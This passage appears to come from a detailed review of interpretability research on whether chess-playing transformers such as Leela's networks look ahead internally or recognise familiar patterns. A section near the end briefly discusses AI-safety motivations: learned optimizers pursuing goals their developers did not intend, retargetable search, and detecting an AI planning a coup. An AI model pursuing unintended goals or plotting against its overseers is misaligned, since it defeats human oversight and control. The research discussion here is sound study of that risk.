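A tree search can store each position separately, while the network has only 64 residual streams, one per square, for all the lines it represents. Two lines that use the same square must share a stream. Cruz excluded puzzles where the player's moves in the two lines share squares, so it is unknown how well the network keeps such lines apart.

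### A missed mate in one

Parallel scoring can go wrong even when the network doesn't need to look deep. In one position that Lin and colleagues traced, White's queen on h3 can capture the pawn on h7 with checkmate, supported by a bishop on d3. A search would find the mate at ply 1 and stop. BT4 gave the mating move only 28.8 percent and preferred a pawn capture on g7. Such errors are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6 percent of 20,000 mates in one.

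The network did represent the relevant facts. Three Lorsa features carry the bishop's control of h7 from d3. Blocking that route lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8 to 23.4 percent, and steering against the features with α = −2 lowered it to 0.7 percent. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook defends, and it was correctly inactive on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 percent.

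The obstacle turned out to be White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing it from the board had almost the same effect as leaving it there and removing the feature that detects it:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Without the feature for the g2 pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
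| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defense. With the pawn in place, it represents the queen as protected and White's position as stable, which favors a more conservative move. Without the pawn, features for a threat from Black's rook appear on g7 instead of g2, and the pawn capture there looks dangerous.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The feature for the g2 pawn is in the first layer and records little more than the pawn's existence, so removing the feature is nearly the same as removing the pawn. The later steps have much smaller effects. Steering the feature that responds to whether the queen is protected raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by 63. Copying the rook threat to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by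 3.2 points, compared with 35.5 for removing the pawn. The researchers have probably found part of the reason for the mistake, but most of the effect of the g2 pawn remains unexplained.

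## Does the network play the move that its look-ahead finds?

BT4's missed mate in one may not be a rare accident. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of related failures in T82, the network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. In these positions, the winning move ranks first at some intermediate layer, but the network plays a different move.

In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1 with check. White recaptures, and Black's rook gives mate on d1 at ply 3. The queen sacrifice has a probability of 88.3 percent after layer 12, 30.6 percent after layer 13 and 5.8 percent in the final output. T82 instead plays a quiet queen retreat to c8, which loses. The probability of that move rises from 0.07 percent after layer 12 to 37.0 percent in the final output.

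### Reading a move from the middle of the network

These percentages come from the logit lens, which passes a layer's activations straight to the policy head and so leaves out everything the later layers would have added.

The method is simple in most modern language models. Each layer there works on a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its result to the original, so the lens only has to apply one final normalization before the output head. (Layer normalization rescales a list of numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies learned weights and biases.) Leela's transformers normalize the stream itself, twice in every layer:

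after attention = norm(α × stream + attention output)

after feed-forward = norm(α × result of the line above + feed-forward output)

For a network with 15 layers, α is (2 × 15)^(1/4), or about 2.34. If the lens fed the activations after layer 9 directly into the policy head, they would skip the ten normalizations in layers 10 to 14. The policy head was trained only on activations that had gone through all of them.

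Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and feed-forward outputs of the later layers to zero but keep the normalizations, recomputing their means and standard deviations. They drop the normalizations' learned biases, because later layers add these too. Keeping the biases changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

Another version of the method, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the final output. That would suppress the disagreements the researchers wanted to study. With an untrained lens, though, an odd reading might only mean that the policy head can't decode that layer's activations.

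### Strength by layer

To check that the policies read from each layer are meaningful, the researchers ran a tournament in which each policy played 400 games against every other, always choosing its top move. They also ran the policies as bots on Lichess against other bots.

| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
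| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 (penultimate) | 1670 | 1482 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2099 |

Strength rises quickly at first, stays near 1,000 through the middle layers, and then more than doubles over the last four. The steady order is good evidence that the lens gives usable policies, though it doesn't prove that every reading is faithful.

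The last layer alone adds 598 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the full network would score about 97 percent against the policy from the penultimate layer. The last layer therefore greatly improves play overall, even if it makes the network's choice of move worse in some puzzles.

On 10,000 positions from engine games, the policies' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread probability over the moves, stays about constant with depth, so they don't simply become more confident. Their ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking until around layer 12. T82 seems to reorder its candidates late, so a move can rank first for many layers without being the final choice.

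### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the Lichess puzzles for these. They say they used Jenner and colleagues' filters, but the thresholds they report are stricter. A weak network had to give the right first move a probability below 5 percent and the opponent's reply a probability above 70 percent. T82 also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent after the earlier moves had been played, so it could finish the combination if given the first move.

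They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while T82 solved 23,601 of the puzzles that passed the filters. They used the original T82 and replayed each puzzle's source game to supply the earlier positions the network needs.

The winning line includes a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, partly because the filters favor sacrifices, and it ends in mate in 45.6 percent. The network replaces the right move with a quiet one in 68.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

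The definition is also looser than the name suggests. In the queen sacrifice example, the right move already leads after layer 0, where four queen captures share 98 percent of the probability. A preference for captures explains that lead, so it shouldn't count as a solution. In another puzzle, T82 is said to have "forgotten" the right move, which ends only 0.13 percentage points behind the top move, at 35.99 percent against 36.12 percent. The better cases are the 3,781 puzzles, 43.7 percent of the total, in which the right move still leads at the penultimate layer.

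T82's value head does better than its policy head, but only when it evaluates positions after a move has been played. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the network's choice. In the example, it gives Black a 1.4 percent chance of winning at the puzzle position and 99.8 percent once the queen has captured on f1.

The averages across all forgotten puzzles show the same gap: the value head's estimate of a win is 21.6 percent before the right move and 75.6 percent after it. So the two heads don't contradict each other about the same position, because the value head doesn't rate it as winning when the network chooses its move. This also helps explain why one-ply value play solves more puzzles than policy play, since the value head evaluates the position after the program has played the sacrifice.

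### Does look-ahead fail in these puzzles?

T82 might get some puzzles wrong because it doesn't look ahead in them. The researchers tested this by repeating the three main experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten set.

The original patching experiment kept an altered position only if it lowered the right move's probability below 10 percent, but in forgotten puzzles that probability often starts low. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. They also removed puzzles in which the relevant squares overlap, which left 5,597 puzzles.

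As in solved puzzles, patching the target squares of ply 3 and later plies had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the effect faded after layer 11 as the information moved to the target square of ply 1. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which makes sense because the move had less probability to begin with.

The researchers then counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the ply 3 square did more damage than 95 percent of patches to a random square. This was true of 85.9 percent of the puzzles.

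Next they cut the single link in L12H12 that carries information from the target square of ply 3 to the target square of ply 1. The log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of forgotten puzzles, about the same result as in the original experiment. In 61.6 percent of these puzzles, cutting this one link had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 together. In the queen sacrifice, it lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent.

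Probes predicted the move at ply 3 with up to 79 percent accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. The same probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the drop may be because moves in those positions are harder to predict.

These results show that information about the right line is present and still supports the right move, but they don't yet show that look-ahead made that move rank first at an intermediate layer. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at the penultimate layer, and counted how often that move no longer ranked first when they cut particular links.

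| Links removed | Right move loses the lead |
|---|---|
| Ply 3 to ply 1 in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Ply 3 to ply 1 in L12H12 and in L13H3, another head | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

This is the most useful of the repeated tests because it concerns the intermediate solution itself. The figures are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. Among all 3,781 puzzles where the right move ranked first at the penultimate layer, cutting both links removed it from first place in 32.2 percent, which is about 1,200 puzzles or 14 percent of the forgotten set. The claim that T82 overrides a move found by look-ahead is well supported for those puzzles. It is plausible for the rest, but a preference for forcing moves could have produced some of the intermediate solutions.

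### A late shift toward safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that late layers favor safe moves, and that this preference outweighs the combination. They measured it with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that scores king safety, threats and other concepts with formulas people wrote. For a concept c, the preference of layer ℓ is

Δc(ℓ) = Σ π(m; ℓ) × [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

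where the sum runs over all legal moves m, and π(m; ℓ) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to the move. The result is the average change in the concept if one drew moves from that layer's policy.

Take the earlier position in which a rook can capture a pawn but must guard the back row, and suppose the capture changes White's king safety by −30 centipawns, the pawn advance by +20 and the knight retreat by 0. A layer that gives the three moves 60, 30 and 10 percent has a preference of

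0.6 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = −12

A later layer with 10, 70 and 20 percent has a preference of +11. The second layer favors king safety more, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to Stockfish's formula.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 positions from engine games. Early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, the policies shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

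The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with many others. Playing strength rises sharply in the same layers, and stronger players also leave their king exposed less often. The measurement comes from ordinary positions, where the shift is probably an improvement, so it doesn't by itself show whether the same shift causes the errors in puzzles.

### Steering against safety

To test the cause, the researchers changed the preference and checked whether the right moves came back. For each concept and layer they computed a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the concept preference of the final output. They averaged it over the same kind of ordinary positions, without using any puzzles, and scaled it to length 1. Then they added it on all 64 squares:

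new activations = old activations + α × (average length of the activations at that layer) × direction

This α is a steering strength, unrelated to the α in the normalization. They tried values between −1.5 and 1.5. For each of 200 random splits of 10,000 general puzzles, they chose the best value on one half and measured the result on the other.

Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 helped most, raising the share of solved puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. Reducing the weight on White's or Black's own king safety helped only in the last layers, where the share reached 90.9 percent. Steering toward making threats or exposing the opponent's king helped at every layer.

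At a fixed strength of −0.5, the best setting solved 519 puzzles that T82 had failed and failed 129 that T82 had solved, about 1.5 percent of T82's solved puzzles. When the researchers applied the same setting to the forgotten set, excluding puzzles that were also in the general set, it recovered 71.7 percent. This second test could not show any losses because T82 fails every puzzle in the forgotten set.

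The control experiment applied the same selection procedure to 50 random directions. The safety-related directions did substantially better, so the gain doesn't come from disturbing the network in just any way. When applied to all of Stockfish's concepts, the procedure selected a safety-related one in all 200 splits, and in 180 of them that concept was the opponent's threats at layer 13.

A more serious worry is that the "safety" concepts may only pick out certain kinds of moves. In 98.3 percent of forgotten puzzles the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice, so a general push toward such moves would also recover many of these puzzles. The researchers measured how well each concept separates these moves from others. Concepts that separate them better tend to steer better, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts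 steer better than this relation predicts, with the largest excess of any concept for the opponent's threats, so move type explains only part of the effect.

On the general puzzles, T82 with steering also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. Together with the other reported percentages, this implies that only about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were new. Steering therefore makes T82 better at puzzles in general, so solving a forgotten puzzle with steering doesn't prove that steering released a solution the network had already found.

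Steering at layer 2 solved 92.1 percent of the puzzles, close to the best late setting, though it lost 186 puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the probability of the right move stayed close to its usual course through the middle of the network, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The early change mostly weakened the late suppression of the right move and did little to strengthen that move beforehand.

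Solving more puzzles does not make the steered network a better player. The network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles also solved more of them, but it played worse.

### What the search would have taught

T82 learned to imitate a search, so it might make these mistakes because the search would also choose the quiet move. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the run that generated T82's training data.

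The search put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have trained the network to play the solution. The penultimate layer had a lower training loss against the target than the final layer in 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 percent of solved puzzles.

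So the target doesn't cause the override, which the researchers describe as a failure of the network. A preference that is right in most training positions carries over to positions where it is wrong. This seems correct, but training minimizes the average loss, so a last layer that helps in most positions and hurts in a few can be the best that a network of this size achieves.

The visit counts are nearly perfect on these puzzles, although Miłosz and colleagues had cited an earlier version of the research to illustrate that visit counts are a poor target for a player without search. The new result fits better with their other criticism, that a searchless player reaches positions its training didn't cover. They conjectured that training on the results of the network's own games would restore the suppressed moves. After this training, their network solved additional puzzles in which the right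 move had ranked second or third, but none in which the move had started with a probability below about 5 percent.

Search corrects most of these errors in the full engine. The researchers compared the normal engine with one whose policy came from the penultimate layer, and counted how often each played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, final layer | Forgotten puzzles, penultimate layer | Solved puzzles, penultimate layer |
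|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy only) | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The first row follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. The later rows show that the search takes longer to try the sacrifice when its policy probability is low. Once the search tries it, the value head rates it as winning, a correction that a searchless player can't make.

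### Predicting moves from a known mechanism

Someone who knew only the experiments on solved puzzles would expect T82 to start the combination whenever the future rook move is represented on its target square and L12H12 carries that information back. This prediction would fail for 27 percent of the puzzles in the solved and forgotten sets combined. A better prediction would also have to account for how strongly the late layers suppress a sacrifice in the given position.

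Nobody can yet calculate whether the network will play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann and colleagues located the suppression mainly in the last layers and found directions that weaken it, but they haven't identified the components that produce it or shown how those components balance safety against a combination. Stockfish's formulas are stand-ins for whatever T82 represents, and they compare positions only one ply apart. Even with the best steering, more than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles stay unsolved.

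The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, so they aren't unique to T82, but the researchers tested the cause only in T82. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* uses a different method to examine a mate that BT4 missed, and it also points to an excessive weight on defense. This offers some independent support for the explanation, but it comes from only one position.

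Errors are just as poor a guide to the mechanism. Patching detected the future move in 85.9 percent of the forgotten puzzles tested, so T82's wrong moves in these puzzles don't show that it failed to look three plies ahead.

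## Is this look-ahead or recognition of familiar patterns?

A critic can accept every experiment on T82's future moves and still deny that the network looks ahead. The LessWrong author p.b. makes the fullest version of this objection and debated it with Jenner in the comments on the post where Jenner and colleagues presented their results.

On the critic's account, the network first learns a crude rule that the knight sacrifice on g6 tends to be good when Black's king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The rule sometimes fails, so training adds exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 could drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, or when a black knight on g2 could capture the rook on h4. After enough examples, the network has a detailed set of conditions for this one combination, which the critic calls a multi-move pattern.

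A network that only recognized a familiar pattern would produce the same experimental results. Several of the pattern's conditions concern h4, so patching that square would lower the probability of the sacrifice. An attention head would have to carry the information from h4 to g6. A probe could predict h4 because the pattern includes the square the rook must reach. The critic concludes that these methods can't distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition even in principle, since both require the same information on h4 and differ only in how the network obtained it.

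A network with general look-ahead would predict a move, compute the resulting position, predict the reply and evaluate the position at the end of the line. It could find the bishop's block even if no training game had combined that bishop with that sacrifice, because it would reuse what it had learned about bishops and checks in other positions. A network that relied on multi-move patterns would miss the block until it had trained on similar cases.

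| | If the network uses multi-move patterns | If it uses general look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rare positions | Skill drops sharply when training contained nothing similar | Skill holds up as long as the network can still predict and judge single moves |
| Deeper mates | Success depends on how natural the first move looks | Success falls with depth, because each ply adds a chance of error |
| Confidence | The right move can come with a modest estimate of winning | The estimate jumps once the network has found the mate |
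| Training data | The network needs many examples of each combination | It needs fewer, because one procedure covers many combinations |

These predictions describe the two extremes. A network that looked three to five plies ahead and relied on patterns beyond that would match the right-hand column for short lines and the left-hand column for long ones.

### A matter of degree

Jenner doubts there is a clear boundary between look-ahead and pattern recognition. A network could learn the g6 sacrifice for exactly those squares. It could learn slightly more and recognize the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn that the h7 pawn is effectively pinned, because capturing on g6 opens the h-file, and that other pieces can therefore safely land on g6 too. Each step makes the mechanism more general, and Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle of a continuous range from simple pattern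 recognition to a general algorithm.

The critic replied that the argument works without a sharp boundary between look-ahead and pattern recognition, as long as some mechanism that is plainly pattern recognition would still produce the published results. The critic accepts that the network has general circuits, such as ones for working out which squares a bishop can reach. The disagreement is about whether the network can chain these circuits in a combination that was missing from its training.

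The dispute is partly about definitions. If look-ahead means using a representation of specific future moves to choose the present one, a pattern that includes "the rook goes to h4" arguably qualifies. How widely the mechanism applies is an empirical question. Jenner's main evidence is that the same attention head carries information back from future squares in many different positions, which is hard to explain if each combination has its own separate pattern. But Cruz found that this head matters mostly for one arrangement of squares and that other arrangements rely on other heads. This fits Jenner's "somewhere in the middle" better than a single general procedure.

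### A test on composed problems

In September 2024 the critic published a test of the predictions about depth and confidence. The test used chess compositions, which are problems that people invent rather than take from games. They often have strange positions and surprising solutions, so they should be unfamiliar to a network trained on games.

The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, then removed those with made-up rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the hard part is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training doesn't reward. So the critic kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

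Without search, Leela's network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. A random player with 30 legal moves would find it about 3 percent of the time. The network's success rate didn't fall as the mates got longer, and overall it solved the deeper ones more often. Its estimate of White's winning chances averaged about 40 percent in the problems it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30 percent in those it failed. In solved problems where White was far behind in material, the estimate averaged around zero, although White had a forced win.

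The depth result is weaker evidence than it appears. The critic's own explanation is that the composer of a short problem has few moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move tends to be especially odd. If so, short problems require less depth but have odder first moves, and the test can't isolate the effect of depth.

Results on puzzles from real games seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that BT4, the larger Leela network, is less accurate on longer mates. The interpretation of this decline depends on whether a puzzle counts as solved after the right first move or only after the whole line. If the whole line is required, one can estimate first-move accuracy by dividing each score by the score for the next shorter mate, assuming that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after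 one turn.

| Mate in | BT4's accuracy | Estimated first-move accuracy, if the score covers the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 91.1% |

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, first-move accuracy falls steadily as the mate gets deeper, as expected if the model looks ahead. Accuracy on whole lines stops falling at around mate in four, and much of its decline is simply because longer lines have more moves to get right. The effect of depth therefore doesn't clearly favor either look-ahead or pattern recognition.

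The confidence result is more damaging to look-ahead. Suppose the network gave White a 100 percent chance whenever it had found the win, and 30 percent, the average for failed problems, whenever it had only guessed. If f is the share of solved problems in which it had found the win, then

f × 100 + (1 − f) × 30 = 40

and f is 1/7, or about 14 percent. The real estimates don't fall neatly into two groups, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the correct first moves didn't come from seeing a forced win.

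That argument has a gap, because the estimate comes from the value head, while the policy head picks the move. A policy head only has to rank the sacrifice above the alternatives, which it could do after finding a promising follow-up without establishing that the line wins. Jenner and colleagues did find similar patching effects in both heads, so look-ahead reaches the value head at least in their puzzles. But the two heads can disagree. Sandmann and colleagues found that in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that the network hasn't calculated the line to its end, but weaker evidence that it ignored future moves altogether.

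Jenner replied that the problems may be too hard. In many of them, Leela might get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural, without representing why it works. The critic had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network, as the original experiments did, but expected people to object that this would select problems that networks are bad at.

By the end of the exchange, Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic conceded that the results also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally benefits from look-ahead. But the critic still thought the test ruled out deliberate calculation as an explanation for a substantial part of the network's success, while Jenner thought the test problems were too unusual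 to support that conclusion. The test does seem to rule out reliable calculation of long forced wins, but it provides little information about three-ply look-ahead in ordinary tactics, where the evidence for look-ahead is strongest.

### How new are the test positions?

Remembering positions from training does not explain how well the 270M network plays. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7 percent of the positions in their test games also appeared in ChessBench's training data, mostly from the opening, but only 133 of the 10,000 puzzle positions (1.33 percent) did. Even if the network had solved all 133 from memory, its accuracy on the remaining puzzles would be 95.3 percent, compared with 95.4 percent on the full set.

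Ruoss and colleagues also conclude that large transformers aren't merely statistical pattern recognizers, but the overlap figures rule out only a lookup table. Moving White's a-pawn one square forward in the knight example might create a new position, but a multi-move pattern would still fit it.

A better test removes a whole class of positions from training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* did this with a 270-million-parameter network trained to predict Stockfish's best move. Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million ChessBench positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same color. They then tested the network on such positions and on even stranger ones. The program around the network didn't filter out illegal moves.

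| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
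| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Two to four white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

In the unusual puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves in 1,000, each time by moving a pinned piece and exposing its own king. This shows that its knowledge of how pieces move isn't tied to the kinds of boards it trained on. Both look-ahead and pattern recognition allow for such general knowledge, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

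The puzzle scores are more relevant. The network fully solved 54.7 percent of the unusual puzzles and 58.8 percent of the ordinary ones. This small drop is evidence against the network relying on narrow patterns tied to particular sets of pieces. Look-ahead could explain the result, but so could recognition of broader patterns, because a third queen moves like the other two and the combination may be familiar.

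Agreement with Stockfish falls much further in the unusual game positions, but this is weak evidence that the network relies on familiar patterns. A player with extra queens is usually winning easily. The ChessBench labels value every forced mate at 100 percent and break ties arbitrarily, so training did not teach the network which of several winning moves Stockfish would prefer. The same problem affects the boards full of knights. If White had 80 legal moves there, a random choice would be in Stockfish's top ten 12.5 percent of the time, and the network's choice was in the top ten 13.8 percent of the time. Many of the other moves probably win as well, so the low score is poor evidence of bad play.

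Full games give a clearer result. The network played five weakened versions of Stockfish in ordinary chess and in Chess960 (Fischer random chess). Its rating was 106 points above its opponents' average in ordinary chess but 132 points below it in Chess960, a drop of nearly 240 points against the same engines. Unfamiliar openings can't explain the whole drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games.

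Like Ruoss and colleagues' own Chess960 test, this evidence favors pattern recognition over look-ahead but does not settle the question, because a network that looks ahead could also misjudge the unfamiliar positions it reaches.

On Lichess, the difference almost disappeared. The network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess, better than 48.5 percent of players, and 1571 in Chess960, better than 42.9 percent. The researchers suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the shuffled start weakens the opponents too.

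They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network finished last in that tournament but won 107 of its 500 games. This result is weak evidence about look-ahead, because even a perfect search would play badly if it kept pursuing the wrong goal.

All of these results come from networks trained on ChessBench, whereas the experiments on future moves used Leela. Nobody has yet shown that a single network represents future moves and still does so in positions unlike its training data.

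The amount of training data is weaker evidence. The critic argues that a network moving from patterns to an algorithm should reach a turning point where it no longer needs much of its stored knowledge. Small networks trained on simple tasks can go through a similar change, called grokking, in which they suddenly switch from memorized answers to a general rule. The critic doubts that Leela reached such a point, and Jenner also guessed that it hasn't. The ChessBench networks improved steadily as the dataset grew from 10,000 to a million games, with no report of a sudden switch. However, a network that looks ahead would also need a lot of data to learn which positions are good.

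### What a fixed number of layers allows

Each of T82's 15 layers can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a forward pass can perform at most 15 sequential steps. Suppose simulating one ply took three layers: one to place the moved piece, one to update the attacks and one to pick the reply. Following a line for five plies would then use all 15 layers, leaving none to evaluate the final position.

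Within a layer, however, the network processes all 64 squares and runs all 24 attention heads in parallel, so it could follow several lines without extra layers. One commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues compared this to beam search, which keeps only a few promising lines at every ply. The network would still have to be selective, because 30 legal moves per position produce 27,000 three-ply lines, and it has only 64 residual streams to represent them.

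The number of layers in a network doesn't strictly limit the length of the lines it can solve. For example, a player can tell whether a king will catch a pawn by checking whether the king is inside an imaginary square, without calculating a nine-ply race. A network with many such shortcuts could solve long problems in a few layers, so success on a long line isn't evidence of a long internal calculation.

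Training may also fail to make full use of the layers. A search program runs the same instructions in a loop, but each layer of these transformers has its own parameters, so the network would have to learn the same step separately in every layer. The commenter pointed out that Ruoss and colleagues' networks gained little beyond about eight layers and suggested making the layers share parameters, so that the network could learn a step once and repeat it. The lack of improvement from extra layers slightly favors the pattern account. But Ruoss and colleagues kept the total number of parameters fixed, so their deeper networks were also narrower, which may have hidden a benefit from the added depth.

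*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that raising a network's skill setting without changing its parameters shifts the work toward deeper layers. Better play may therefore need more sequential steps. Those extra steps could calculate future moves, but they could just as well combine simple patterns into more complicated ones.

Complexity theorists have proved that, for chess generalized to an n-by-n board, the time needed to determine the winner grows faster than any fixed power of n in the worst case. A transformer with a fixed number of layers compares every pair of the board's n² squares, so its work grows only as roughly n⁴. A single network with the same parameters for every board size therefore can't evaluate all positions on all boards correctly. This result about larger boards doesn't necessarily settle whether a network looks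 ahead or recognizes familiar patterns.

But real chess has only one board size and a finite number of positions. In principle, an enormous table could store the right move for each position and return it in a single step. The theorem also concerns perfect play in the hardest positions, while T82 only has to play well in most. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out very strong searchless play on an ordinary board, or a few plies of internal look-ahead.

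### Why people who study learned optimization cared

The question attracted interest beyond chess because of a concern that training might produce a network that searches for actions to achieve a goal its developers didn't intend. Such a network could pursue that goal effectively in situations they never tested. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made this concern prominent. According to Jenner, the paper's definition of an optimizer requires the system to represent its objective explicitly.

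Look-ahead in Leela doesn't meet that condition. The network could represent a rook move to h4 and choose the knight sacrifice because of it without representing the goal of winning anywhere. A more worrying kind of search would be retargetable, meaning that someone could replace the goal of winning with losing every piece, and the same machinery would search for ways to do that. Jenner and colleagues didn't look for retargetable search, and Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to have it.

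Jenner rates the paper as scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety." The largest share of the motivation for the project, about 35 percent, was to practice explaining complicated algorithms inside networks at a high level. Only about 10 percent was to find out whether learned search arises naturally, and another 10 percent was to have a simple example of it to study. Jenner told Filan that chess is unusually clean and that planning in a language model might look quite different.

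One reader of the post was more optimistic, suggesting that if similar methods worked on AI systems that plan in the real world, people could identify the future actions that justify a system's present ones and find out whether it was planning a coup. Jenner agreed that this might not require an explicit objective but had doubts. The rules of chess are simple and known, and researchers can use a stronger engine to learn which future line to look for. For a system acting in the real world, they might not have a single example in which they knew its true reasons. Even for Leela, Jenner didn't think the results could show whether the network was trying to win or pursuing some other goal that usually coincides with winning.

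### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The critic proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. Developers would remove one tactical motif from the mate-prediction data but keep it in the move-prediction data. A network that looks ahead could still detect mates involving that motif by following its own predicted moves to the mate. The critic expected a network that relies on patterns to miss them nearly every time, because it would have no examples linking the motif to mate.

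Jenner expected success if the motif was narrow but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-row mates. If both outputs share most of the network, knowledge of the motif could pass from one to the other without any look-ahead. Removing a combination from all the training data while keeping its parts would be a cleaner test. For example, the network would train on rook mates along the h-file and on bishops blocking other checks, but never on a bishop blocking a rook on the h-file. The study of unusual boards showed that filtering ChessBench and training a new network is practical.

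Another test would use help-mates, problems in which Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. Many ordinary patterns for attack and defense are useless or misleading in these problems. The critic suggested training Leela further on them, because a general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly when the pieces move as usual and only the choice of Black's replies changes. Jenner also expected Leela to learn faster than a new network but thought that most of the advantage would come from something closer to pattern recognition, so faster learning alone wouldn't settle the dispute. Researchers could repeat the training with the known look-ahead heads disabled and measure how much of the advantage disappears.

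Changing the rules would allow a similar comparison. Developers could alter how the knight moves, train the network further only on quiet positions with the new rule, and then test it on combinations several plies long. If it calculates lines from general knowledge of how pieces move, its tactics should adapt to the new rule, whereas if it has stored each combination separately, it should keep playing sacrifices that no longer work.

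Any test on strange positions also has to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions for testing language models: well-known openings, positions reached by 20 random plies, and boards with randomly placed pieces. Leela, included as a reference with two seconds of search per position, lost an average of 4 to 54 centipawns per move depending on the set, so the sets aren't equally hard even for an engine that searches. Running Leela's network without search on the same positions would show how much more it loses than the full engine as positions become less familiar.

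Researchers could also apply activation patching to each of the composed problems. If look-ahead produced some of the correct first moves, patching the target square of ply 3 should have the largest effect in the problems where the network is confident of winning. If the size of the effect were unrelated to confidence, the critic's explanation would be considerably more plausible.

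## Do networks that play other games learn to plan internally?

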